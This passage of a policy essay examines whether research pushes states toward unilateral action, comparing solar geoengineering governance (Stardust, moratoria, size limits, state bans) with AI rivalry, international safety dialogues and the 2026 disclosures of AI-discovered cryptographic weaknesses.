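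Outside experts were similarly divided about the whole set of papers. In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, Keith praised the work on coatings but thought the company was still "a few orders of magnitude" short of a practical way to disperse the particles. He saw no reason to think the particles would be safer than sulfur. Ali Akherati of Reflective noted that sulfuric acid in the stratosphere would condense onto the particles, so they might have much the same surface as ordinary sulfate, and the same problems.

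Stardust is the best evidence so far for the argument that research leads towards use. A university group can publish a discouraging result and move on, but Stardust's investors get their money back only if some government buys. One large customer might be enough, and finding one would be easier than getting dozens of countries to agree. The company also says openly that it wants to change the debate, and in a letter of April 2026 it urged people to stop asking whether anyone should research the technology and start asking what a safe option would look like (Stardust, 2026). Opponents call this "normalization", which Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* describes as the most common mechanism in slippery slope arguments.

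The company defends its work by arguing that governments may need the technology in a hurry. Yedvab told DW that the worst outcome would be for governments to decide in ten years that they had to deploy and find the research and engineering unfinished. Bodansky and Parker would recognise this concern about panic. But finishing the work early is a reason to expect a better deployment, not restraint, since a finished product would leave a frightened government less time to reconsider.

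Stardust can have only a limited effect by itself. Someone still has to build the aircraft, and analysts told Hiar that the company would probably need support, or at least tacit acceptance, from both the United States and China. This agrees with Horton and colleagues' finding about the two superpowers. Stardust therefore makes unilateral deployment somewhat easier for a superpower that already wants it, but a weaker customer would still face the same opposition.

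Some supporters of public research, such as Quentin Scott of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, an American campaign group, argue instead that private companies filled a gap left by the US government's failure to invest. Companies probably do find it easier to lead where there is little public research, but the dates do not show that more of it would have kept Stardust out. ARIA's programme and Stardust's second round of investment both came in 2025, and the company told SRM360 that it had relationships with more than two dozen other organisations. Public and private research may well help each other grow, because a company can hire scientists trained with public money and gain credibility by publishing with them. Kravitz suspected Stardust of seeking that kind of legitimacy.

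Stardust's staff have also entered the debate about monitoring. Spector co-wrote the December article with Kushnir, arguing that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would require. This may be partly right, since a manufactured particle should be easier to trace than sulfate, which also comes from volcanoes. But a state that wanted to hide its programme could use sulfate, and the proposal would give the company's product a purpose before anyone had decided to deploy.

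### Governments and strategic advantage

The United States and China, the two states most able to deploy alone, have published little and appear to have spent little. The American government has spent or committed a total of $26.5 million. China has publicly reported $1.8 million and no plans for more, though SRM360 warns that information is scarce. There is no sign of government spending in India, which is often named as a possible deployer because of its heat.

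China has a large weather modification programme. In 2020 its government announced plans to extend artificial rain and snow to more than half of the country by 2025. Cloud seeding is a different technology from solar geoengineering, but outsiders may not distinguish between them. The Wire China (2022) quotes Isabel Hilton, the founder of an environmental group that works on China, who worries about both China's expanding weather modification and how glibly American scientists discuss their own research. The same article reports that in 2021 American intelligence agencies saw an "increasing chance" that countries would test and deploy large-scale solar geoengineering unilaterally. Five years later no country is known to have done so, but the assessment shows that officials were already thinking about rivals when there was still very little research.

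Carnegie's November 2026 collection, edited by Lazard, finds that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue these technologies, and the research behind them, to gain a strategic advantage. Its six articles examine the interests of several countries and industries. It describes their strategies as unformed but changing quickly, and presents its findings as inferences from public information.

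A French report reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. According to Planetary Security Initiative's summary of it, *From a climate tool to an instrument of power* (2026), competition over technological capabilities is shaping the development of stratospheric aerosol injection more than international cooperation is. The report finds that a deploying state would depend on an aerospace industry, a supply of particles, and satellites and instruments for monitoring. Few countries have all three. Kelkar writes that some American commentators now speak of "weather sovereignty" and argue that the United States cannot leave the capability to its rivals.

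The claim about strategic advantage is well founded for companies, because Stardust is seeking patents and contracts, but the evidence for states is weaker. The American government has committed less than $400,000 from 2026 on, and governments in a race would probably spend more. Either the rivalry is still mostly talk or the spending is secret, and published accounts cannot show which. Talk of rivalry can still matter if officials on the other side believe it.

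The French report itself shows how suspicion spreads. It advises the European Union to strengthen its own research, detection and monitoring, partly for military preparedness, because other countries and companies are ahead. This is a mild form of the process Parson described, in which one state's research gives another a reason to begin. The advice concerns monitoring more than aircraft, so following it would be more likely to deter secret use than to lead Europe to deploy the technology.

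The European Commission's scientific advisers were more cautious in December 2024. *Climate interventions*, a factsheet from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that they recommended further research, transparent public funding and support for international assessments. They also advised the EU to agree on a moratorium on using the technology. A government that followed this advice would study the technology's effects while committing not to use it, roughly as the US National Academies recommended in 2015.

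### When to make rules

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with most new technologies, now known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, a society can easily change or stop a technology, but it does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time it knows, jobs, investments and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Solar geoengineering is still at the early stage, with no deployment fleet and no reliable forecasts of its effects on regional rainfall. Research into its consequences reduces this ignorance, while research into capability brings the later stage closer through lock-in. A government can ease the dilemma by funding consequence research well before capability research. Stardust has made that harder, since private investors can fund capability research whenever they like.

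The dilemma is worse when several states are involved because, as Parson warned, a major power is hard to stop once it has committed itself. Other countries may also have less time than they expect, since a state acting alone could be ready before a coordinated global effort. CFG thinks a deployment on less than a global scale could in theory happen within five years and without public oversight, while a well-coordinated global deployment would need at least a decade.

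### Size limits for experiments

Edward Parson and David Keith proposed a way around the dilemma in the journal *Science* in 2013. Governments would oversee research, declare a moratorium on large interventions, and let very small experiments proceed under ordinary rules. They suggested measuring an experiment's size by how much it would change the Earth's energy balance. The moratorium would cover anything above about 0.01 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe, and the limit for small experiments would be about 10,000 times lower.

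If 1°C of cooling requires a change of about 1.2 watts per square metre, Horton and colleagues' estimates of the sulfur needed put the upper limit at roughly 8,000 to 80,000 tonnes a year and the lower limit at roughly one to eight tonnes. Harvard's one or two kilograms would have been hundreds of times smaller than the lower limit. The secret programme in the 2019 summer-school scenario, at 0.1 watts per square metre, would have been ten times the upper limit.

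The Australian ethicist Clive Hamilton replied that governance should come before research. A size limit is based only on an experiment's physical effects, but critics like Hamilton worry mainly about political effects such as lock-in and normalization. On this view, the scientists who propose the limits are also assuming that small-scale research is harmless, which is the point in dispute.

Parker (2014), in *Governing solar geoengineering research as it leaves the laboratory*, accepted that governance before research was desirable, but concluded that delaying experiments would probably be an ineffective way to achieve it, and even counterproductive. McLaren took a middle position in *Solar Climate Intervention*, a 2021 set of letters in Issues in Science and Technology responding to Bodansky and Parker. He accused them of offering a false choice between restricting research and extending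 it, and wanted multilateral research to wait until binding international standards and public engagement were in place. Like the National Academies, he thought that small experiments could reveal little about large-scale effects. If so, delaying them would do less harm.

Parson and Keith's size limits are easier to check than rules about purpose, but they miss work that involves little or no release, and this weakness is more serious now than it was in 2013. Stardust has developed particles, a dispersal system and a business plan without releasing anything near the lower limit. The limits would permit almost all of this work, even though it is the research most likely to make deployment easier. Hamilton's rule would cover it if someone enforced the rule on private companies, but governments have so far failed to agree on much weaker measures. In the meantime, a state or company that did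 not want to wait would be free to proceed.

A government could avoid part of this problem by licensing capability research within its own borders. It could require approval for work on particles, nozzles and aircraft, whatever the size of the release, but not for climate modelling. It would not need other countries to agree, though its companies might move elsewhere.

### The 2010 biodiversity decision

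The main international restriction comes from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting nature. In 2010 its members adopted decision X/33. The decision invites governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis to justify it and they have properly considered the risks. It makes an exception for small scientific studies in a controlled setting.

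The members reaffirmed the decision in Cali in 2024 (Hassan 2024, *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*). Campaigners treat it as a moratorium. ETC Group (2024), which opposes geoengineering, argues that several member countries sponsor or allow experiments that may violate it. But the decision is not legally binding, and its wording leaves room for disagreement about what counts as small or controlled. The United States, one of the two states best able to deploy alone, has never joined the convention.

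The decision also makes research the way to lift its restriction, which lasts until the science is adequate. A government that wanted to deploy could pay for the studies, declare the scientific basis adequate and say that it had respected the decision. The exception for small studies seems to rest on the same assumption as Parson and Keith's limits, that a physically harmless experiment needs no special control.

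### Failed resolutions at the United Nations

Attempts to go beyond the 2010 decision have failed, including a 2024 Swiss proposal for an expert group and a rival proposal for a ban. Opponents of the Swiss proposal saw it as a disguised attempt to legitimise the technology, according to The Verge Today's *Solar geoengineering international rules stalemate*.

Both sides had a reasonable fear. An official assessment could make the technology look like a normal option, as the British record may suggest. But without one, countries that cannot do their own research depend on whatever the United States, Britain or Stardust chooses to publish. The deadlock has not stopped research anywhere, but it has left the richest funders to decide what gets studied. More than 99% of the money has come from the Global North.

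### The non-use agreement

The campaign for a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering, which began in January 2022, wants governments to commit individually instead of waiting for a treaty. They would refuse to fund the technology's development, ban outdoor experiments on their territory, grant no patents for it, and promise not to deploy it even if someone else developed it. They would also oppose including it in international climate policy. Heatmap describes this as a call to end public funding for research in the field. The campaign's own text is a little narrower, since it covers development and does not prohibit climate research as such.

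On paper, the proposal separates research into the consequences of solar geoengineering from research that builds the capability to do it. The patent rule would directly hurt Stardust's business, which few other proposals would do. The promise not to deploy would give other governments something to hold a signatory to, even if it weren't legally binding.

Barrett's objection to bans applies here too, since the states most likely to act alone could refuse to sign. Signatories might also know less about what the others were doing, but only if they cut back on modelling and monitoring. That is a real risk, because many researchers work on both consequences and design, and a cautious funding agency might drop the whole subject. There is little evidence yet of how such commitments work. The campaign can cite Harvard's decision as a sign that opposition has an effect, while its critics can cite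 the elevenfold increase in funding.

### Bans in American states

American states have passed some of the strictest laws. In 2024, Tennessee banned releases intended to affect temperature, weather or sunlight. Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025, and Florida made violations a felony. Some supporters of these laws believe that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals, a conspiracy theory much older than most of the research. *Bipartisan Backlash Against Geoengineering and Carbon Removal in the United States* (McBride, 2025) treats the resistance as a wider political reaction that crosses party lines. Mexico had already announced a ban on experiments in January 2023, after Make Sunsets launched balloons there without permission.

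Publicity about solar geoengineering made some governments more hostile to it, and a private release in Mexico led to a prohibition instead of imitation. These reactions count against the simple view that research leads step by step to use. But the hostility is often unrelated to scientific findings, so it gives little support to the claim that research restrains states by revealing harm.

The state bans could also restrict the wrong people. They apply to universities and companies, whose outdoor work would probably be small and fairly easy for outsiders to examine. States generally cannot regulate the federal government, so a ban in Florida would probably not stop a US Air Force programme. Hannah Safford, a former White House climate adviser, told Hiar that the US government had shown more interest in banning climate science than in governing new technology thoughtfully. She warned that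 this left other countries, companies and individuals free to move ahead.

With few public rules to follow, Stardust published its own 14-page set of safety principles for the field in April 2026, as Hiar (2026) reports in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*. Shuchi Talati, who heads a non-profit working on fair decisions about the technology, objected that a company cannot define safety by its own standards and then certify that it meets them. Her group is drafting alternative standards with the American Geophysical Union, the Natural Resources Defense Council and others. These would be more independent but also voluntary, and a government could still buy from a company that ignored them.

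## Artificial intelligence research and rivalry between states

Solar geoengineering has so far produced more talk of rivalry than government spending. Artificial intelligence (AI) has produced both, and its researchers have published many of their basic methods, which makes it easier to see how states react to one another's work. But a state could act alone with AI in several ways, rather than through a single act like spraying the stratosphere. It could use an unsafe system whose failures would spread abroad, let software choose military targets, or break the codes that protect other countries' messages. Most of the evidence concerns the earlier decision to start or expand a programme.

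### Who gains from a published result

In February 2019 the American company OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passable English, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics of the decision borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the manufacturer first and the public soon afterwards. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile.

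Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that these arguments do not automatically apply to AI. In their framework, the effect of publishing a result depends on whether it helps attackers more than defenders. This depends on whether each side would have found the result anyway and could use it, whether a defence exists, and what it would cost to put that defence in place everywhere. These factors usually favour publishing software flaws, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Defence is harder in other cases. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and people cannot easily stop trusting voices they know. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

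They also argue that publication most helps those who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. This suggests that it helps the United States and China least, since their researchers could discover most things themselves, and helps the countries just behind them most. Publication therefore tends to increase the number of states able to act, and in the calculations on the unilateralist's curse, a larger number made a mistaken deployment more likely.

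The framework covers deliberate misuse but leaves out military instability, so it can help researchers judge whether a paper makes an attack easier, but not whether the paper would alarm a rival government. Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to ignore the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing and ask what they would want the whole field to do. This is good advice for a profession with shared norms, but a government cannot set policy for its rivals.

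### Inspecting a technology with many uses

States could limit a dangerous technology by treaty and still publish research on it if they could check that everyone was complying. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so having both cannot by itself explain why some arms control fails. They argue that this dual use matters because it affects what states can learn about one another and what they must reveal.

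In their account, two features of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it: how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy. Inspectors need much more access to catch cheating if the two uses look alike. When the technology is widespread, that access also exposes military and commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty. Agreement is hardest when both problems occur together, because inspections intrusive enough to detect cheating reveal more than governments will accept.

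Limits on AI are hard to verify because the same chips can train a model to read crop images or to find missile launchers, and an inspector who examined the model closely enough to tell which would learn a good deal about how it works. Limits on a fleet of aircraft for stratospheric spraying should be easier to verify. The fleet's purpose might be disputed, but the aircraft would be few, specialised and separate from the rest of the economy, so a state could open them to inspection without exposing much else. The difficulty of controlling AI is therefore a poor guide to the prospects for an agreement on spraying.

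### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

The best-known claim that visible progress sets off a rival's programme concerns AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one, with a huge audience watching in China. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment".

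Some direct evidence supports a link. When the plan came out, *The New York Times* quoted two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI and who said that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese armed forces, found that military thinkers also treated the match as a turning point, because it suggested that machines could help with the kind of strategy commanders use.

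China's AI policy began before AlphaGo's match in March 2016. A State Council document on the internet economy had listed AI as a priority in July 2015. Chinese ministries issued a three-year AI plan two months after the match, which left little time to draft a policy from scratch. The White House published two reports on AI in October 2016, giving Chinese officials another foreign example. The 2017 plan does not mention AlphaGo, but it says that major countries are treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security, which was true regardless of the match.

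AlphaGo therefore probably raised the priority of a policy that was already under way. Officials also seem to have reacted to the match and not to the research paper. DeepMind had explained its method in *Nature* in January 2016, and engineers used that explanation. By March 2017 a program from the Chinese company Tencent had won a computer Go tournament in Tokyo. But withholding the paper would not have prevented the political reaction, because the televised match drew politicians' attention. In Bostrom's terms, the match was an attention hazard and the paper was at most a data hazard.

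### Stated reasons and dates since 2017

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, cited China's plan to lead the field as a reason for much more federal spending. This is better evidence of a reaction than the AlphaGo story, because the commission named the Chinese goal in its own report. However, that goal was a published policy rather than a scientific result.

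A closer test came on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1 and a paper explaining how it had trained it. A week later President Donald Trump called the company's progress a wake-up call for American industry. By then he had already announced Stargate, a private project to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January, and signed an order on American leadership in AI on 23 January. Both came too soon after R1's release to have begun as responses to it, though the release gave the administration a good argument for what it was already doing.

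Later American documents continued to give rivalry as a reason. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. An order of November 2025, which set up a programme to use AI in government science, repeats the idea and compares the programme to the Manhattan Project. Yet in December 2025 Trump said that the American company Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips to approved customers in China. A government guided mainly by the race would be unlikely to allow such sales, so the documents may overstate how much rivalry influences American policy.

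Chinese statements are usually less direct. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership that China had to face up to its gaps in AI and become self-reliant in chips and basic software. In October 2025 the party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in key technologies. American export controls explain this drive at least as well as American research does, because a country that cannot buy the best chips has a reason to make its own even if it does not fear what others are doing with them.

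On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the American agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, issued a statement with two other federal bodies. It opened with a reference to the country's long lead in advanced technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, commented on the same events and linked cooperation between AI companies and the government to "America's commercial leadership and our national security" (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*).

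Officials have good reasons to mention a rival even when it did not influence their decisions, because doing so helps them win funding and resist regulation. To show that a rival did influence a decision, a historian would need a budget or order that changed after an event and was not already in preparation, or private papers that explain the decision. Such papers allowed historians to check British and American fears of German germ warfare, but the equivalent papers on AI are still closed.

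### Cooperation between rivals

If shared research restrains states, the effect should be clearest where American and Chinese scientists study the dangers of AI together. Their joint work includes the International AI Safety Report. About 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the first edition, which appeared in January 2025 with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, including the United States and China. A second edition followed in February 2026. The reports summarise evidence and do not recommend policies, so they can give governments the same information but cannot align their goals.

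At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines" for AI. Among other things, no system should help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. Participants at a meeting in Singapore in 2025 listed research priorities and identified work that competitors could share without giving up an advantage, such as ways to verify what a system can do.

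In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the clearest limit the two governments have accepted. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had run unofficial talks on military AI since 2019, so the timing fits Victor's idea that norms can grow from contacts between experts. But neither government was known to want AI to control its nuclear weapons, and the agreement provides no way to verify compliance. Official talks on AI risk in Geneva that May had ended without a joint statement.

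Shared testing has developed mainly among friendly countries. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of government AI safety institutes, which has run joint tests of models. The United States is a member, but China is not and set up its own association of institutions in February 2025. Common tests would help most if rivals trusted the results, and the network cannot create that trust while China, one of the two main rivals, is outside it.

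Support for principles on military AI has weakened. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on the subject, and each ended with a non-binding declaration.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit endorsed its declaration. Governments knew far more about AI in 2026 than in 2023, so knowledge was not enough to keep the superpowers committed even to voluntary principles. But it may not have been why they withdrew their support, because the later texts were also more specific, which made them harder to endorse, and the American government had changed.

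States have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. The expert group works by consensus, so any military power can block a result. Its mandate required it to report to a review conference in November 2026, and no treaty specific to these weapons is in force. The obstacle that Vaynman and Volpe describe is severe here, because the same drone may or may not need a human operator, depending on its software.

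### The lattice results

In cryptography, AI research found weaknesses that a single state could exploit, and the documents show in some detail how one government responded.

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. Much of the cryptography that now protects the internet would fail against a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built. Governments are therefore replacing it with "post-quantum" systems based on different mathematics. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by the AI company Anthropic in July 2026, describes two attacks that the company's model Claude helped to find. One was on a proposed post-quantum signature scheme and the other on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use.

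On 30 November Anthropic published a new method for attacking some lattice problems with a quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains what it does. The American standards use lattices assembled from blocks with extra algebraic structure, which makes them faster. If *n* is the size of a block and the number of blocks stays fixed, the running time of the attack grows roughly as

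*n*^(*c* log *n*)

where *c* is a constant. This is far slower growth than cryptographers had expected. With *c* set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the time from 2^64 to 2^81 steps. If the time grew as 2^*n*, it would rise from 2^256 to 2^512.

The real attack needs far more computation than this. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the weakest versions of the standards. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, so they do not rely on the kind of growth that the attack undermines. The panel still expects the attack to improve.

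Publication helped defenders in this case. Anthropic gave the results two weeks in advance to several cryptographers, who could then tell users to continue the switch to post-quantum systems, choose the strongest settings and combine systems that rest on different mathematics. The results also included evidence in favour of lattices without the extra structure, so designers learned which foundations to trust more and which to trust less. A rival learned the same things but could not use them to read anyone's messages.

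### The private discoveries

Different findings caused the dispute. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the US government. The weaknesses do not affect the new American standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They also plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

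The government had referred to these discoveries three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the three-agency statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA urged owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up the replacement at once, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Eight large technology companies supported the call. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) quotes a cryptographer who said such a warning from the NSA was rare.

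It is less certain whether the government also tried to slow the research. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked the two companies some weeks earlier to pause their work on cryptography and to limit any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, noted that nobody involved had confirmed this. VandeHei then reported that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the agency was disputing such accounts by 8 December. The joint statement announces no pause and neither confirms nor denies the request.

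VandeHei reports that officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption. If that is right, American officials thought research by American companies could help a rival even before anyone published it. Keeping the results secret does not remove this danger if spies can reach the laboratory, which is the best argument for doing less of the research.

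The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, by contrast, argues that slowing discovery is a mistake (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that researchers should take care over when and how they disclose a weakness in a system that people rely on. But she says that cryptography became trustworthy by surviving decades of open attack, and that nobody can assume mathematics will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article says, and the companies that cite her also have an interest in continuing the research. Still, two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which supports her argument because it suggests that a third might do the same.

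This evidence is limited because both companies are American and have some of the most capable models in the world. A foreign laboratory might need another year or more. A pause could then be valuable, but only if engineers used the time to replace vulnerable systems.

Secrecy also had drawbacks for the public. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government would not say which systems were affected, and that experts who knew had, as he understood it, promised to stay silent. The statement from NIST (2026), the agency that sets civilian standards, named no algorithms. People outside government had to rely mostly on the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because it also breaks codes. Foreign governments have even more reason to distrust it, and could treat the experts' silence as a clue, much as Flyorov did with the missing papers on fission.

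### Silence, a warning or full publication

A state that alone knows of a weakness in an encryption system can read other countries' messages. This is a fairly pure form of unilateral action, since the victims neither agree to it nor find out. Publishing the weakness gives rivals the same power for a time, but it also leads everyone to replace the system, after which nobody can exploit the weakness.

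Suppose that nobody replaces a system until they are warned of its weakness, and that replacing it then takes three years. A rival records all the traffic it can and would find the weakness on its own in two years. Using these invented numbers, the table shows how exposed messages would be over ten years.

| What the first state does | Time the rival can read messages as they are sent | Messages the rival can eventually read |
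|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 8 years | 10 years' worth |
| Publishes the method | 3 years | 3 years' worth |
| Gives a warning but withholds the method | 1 year | 3 years' worth |
| Gives a warning that helps the rival find the method in one year | 2 years | 3 years' worth |

The best option is to issue a warning without revealing the method, even if the warning gives the rival a useful hint. This is roughly what the American government and the companies chose. But it does not protect old messages, because a rival that has recorded them can read them once it finds the method. For secrets that must last for decades, all that matters is how soon the encryption is replaced, so the months between the companies' first private reports and the public warning may have exposed more of them.

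A codebreaking agency would still be tempted to keep such weaknesses secret, because it could protect its own country's most secret networks and continue reading everybody else's messages. The NSA once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and used it for spying. After the agency lost control of its tool for exploiting the flaw, Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. Two months later, North Korean hackers used the same flaw to damage hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed the patch. In 2026 the NSA did warn the public about the new weaknesses, but no public document shows whether it used them first.

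The Windows case also shows that a fix can exist long before everyone has it. The NSA similarly says that owners cannot update some hardware with built-in cryptography and will have to replace it. A rich government can replace hardware faster than a poor one, so a public warning protects some countries years before others.

### Technologies with no repair

For many dangerous technologies, defenders have nothing to replace. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of uranium enrichment research. Publishing it in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but done almost nothing to protect those cities, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better shelter. The same is true of research on a virus for which no vaccine is possible.

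Solar geoengineering is closer to these cases than to cryptography. A country that learned how spraying could disrupt its monsoon could store grain and dig wells, but it could not replace the monsoon, and no countermeasure yet exists. The usual argument in computer security is that publishing an attack leads people to fix the weakness. That argument therefore gives little support to publishing aircraft designs or harmful spraying patterns.

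A warning about spraying can still protect a country, because a large spraying programme would be visible and governments that knew in advance how it would affect them could agree on a response before it began. By contrast, a state can exploit a broken code for years without anyone noticing, so it can expect almost no penalty, and its victims depend almost entirely on the code being repaired.
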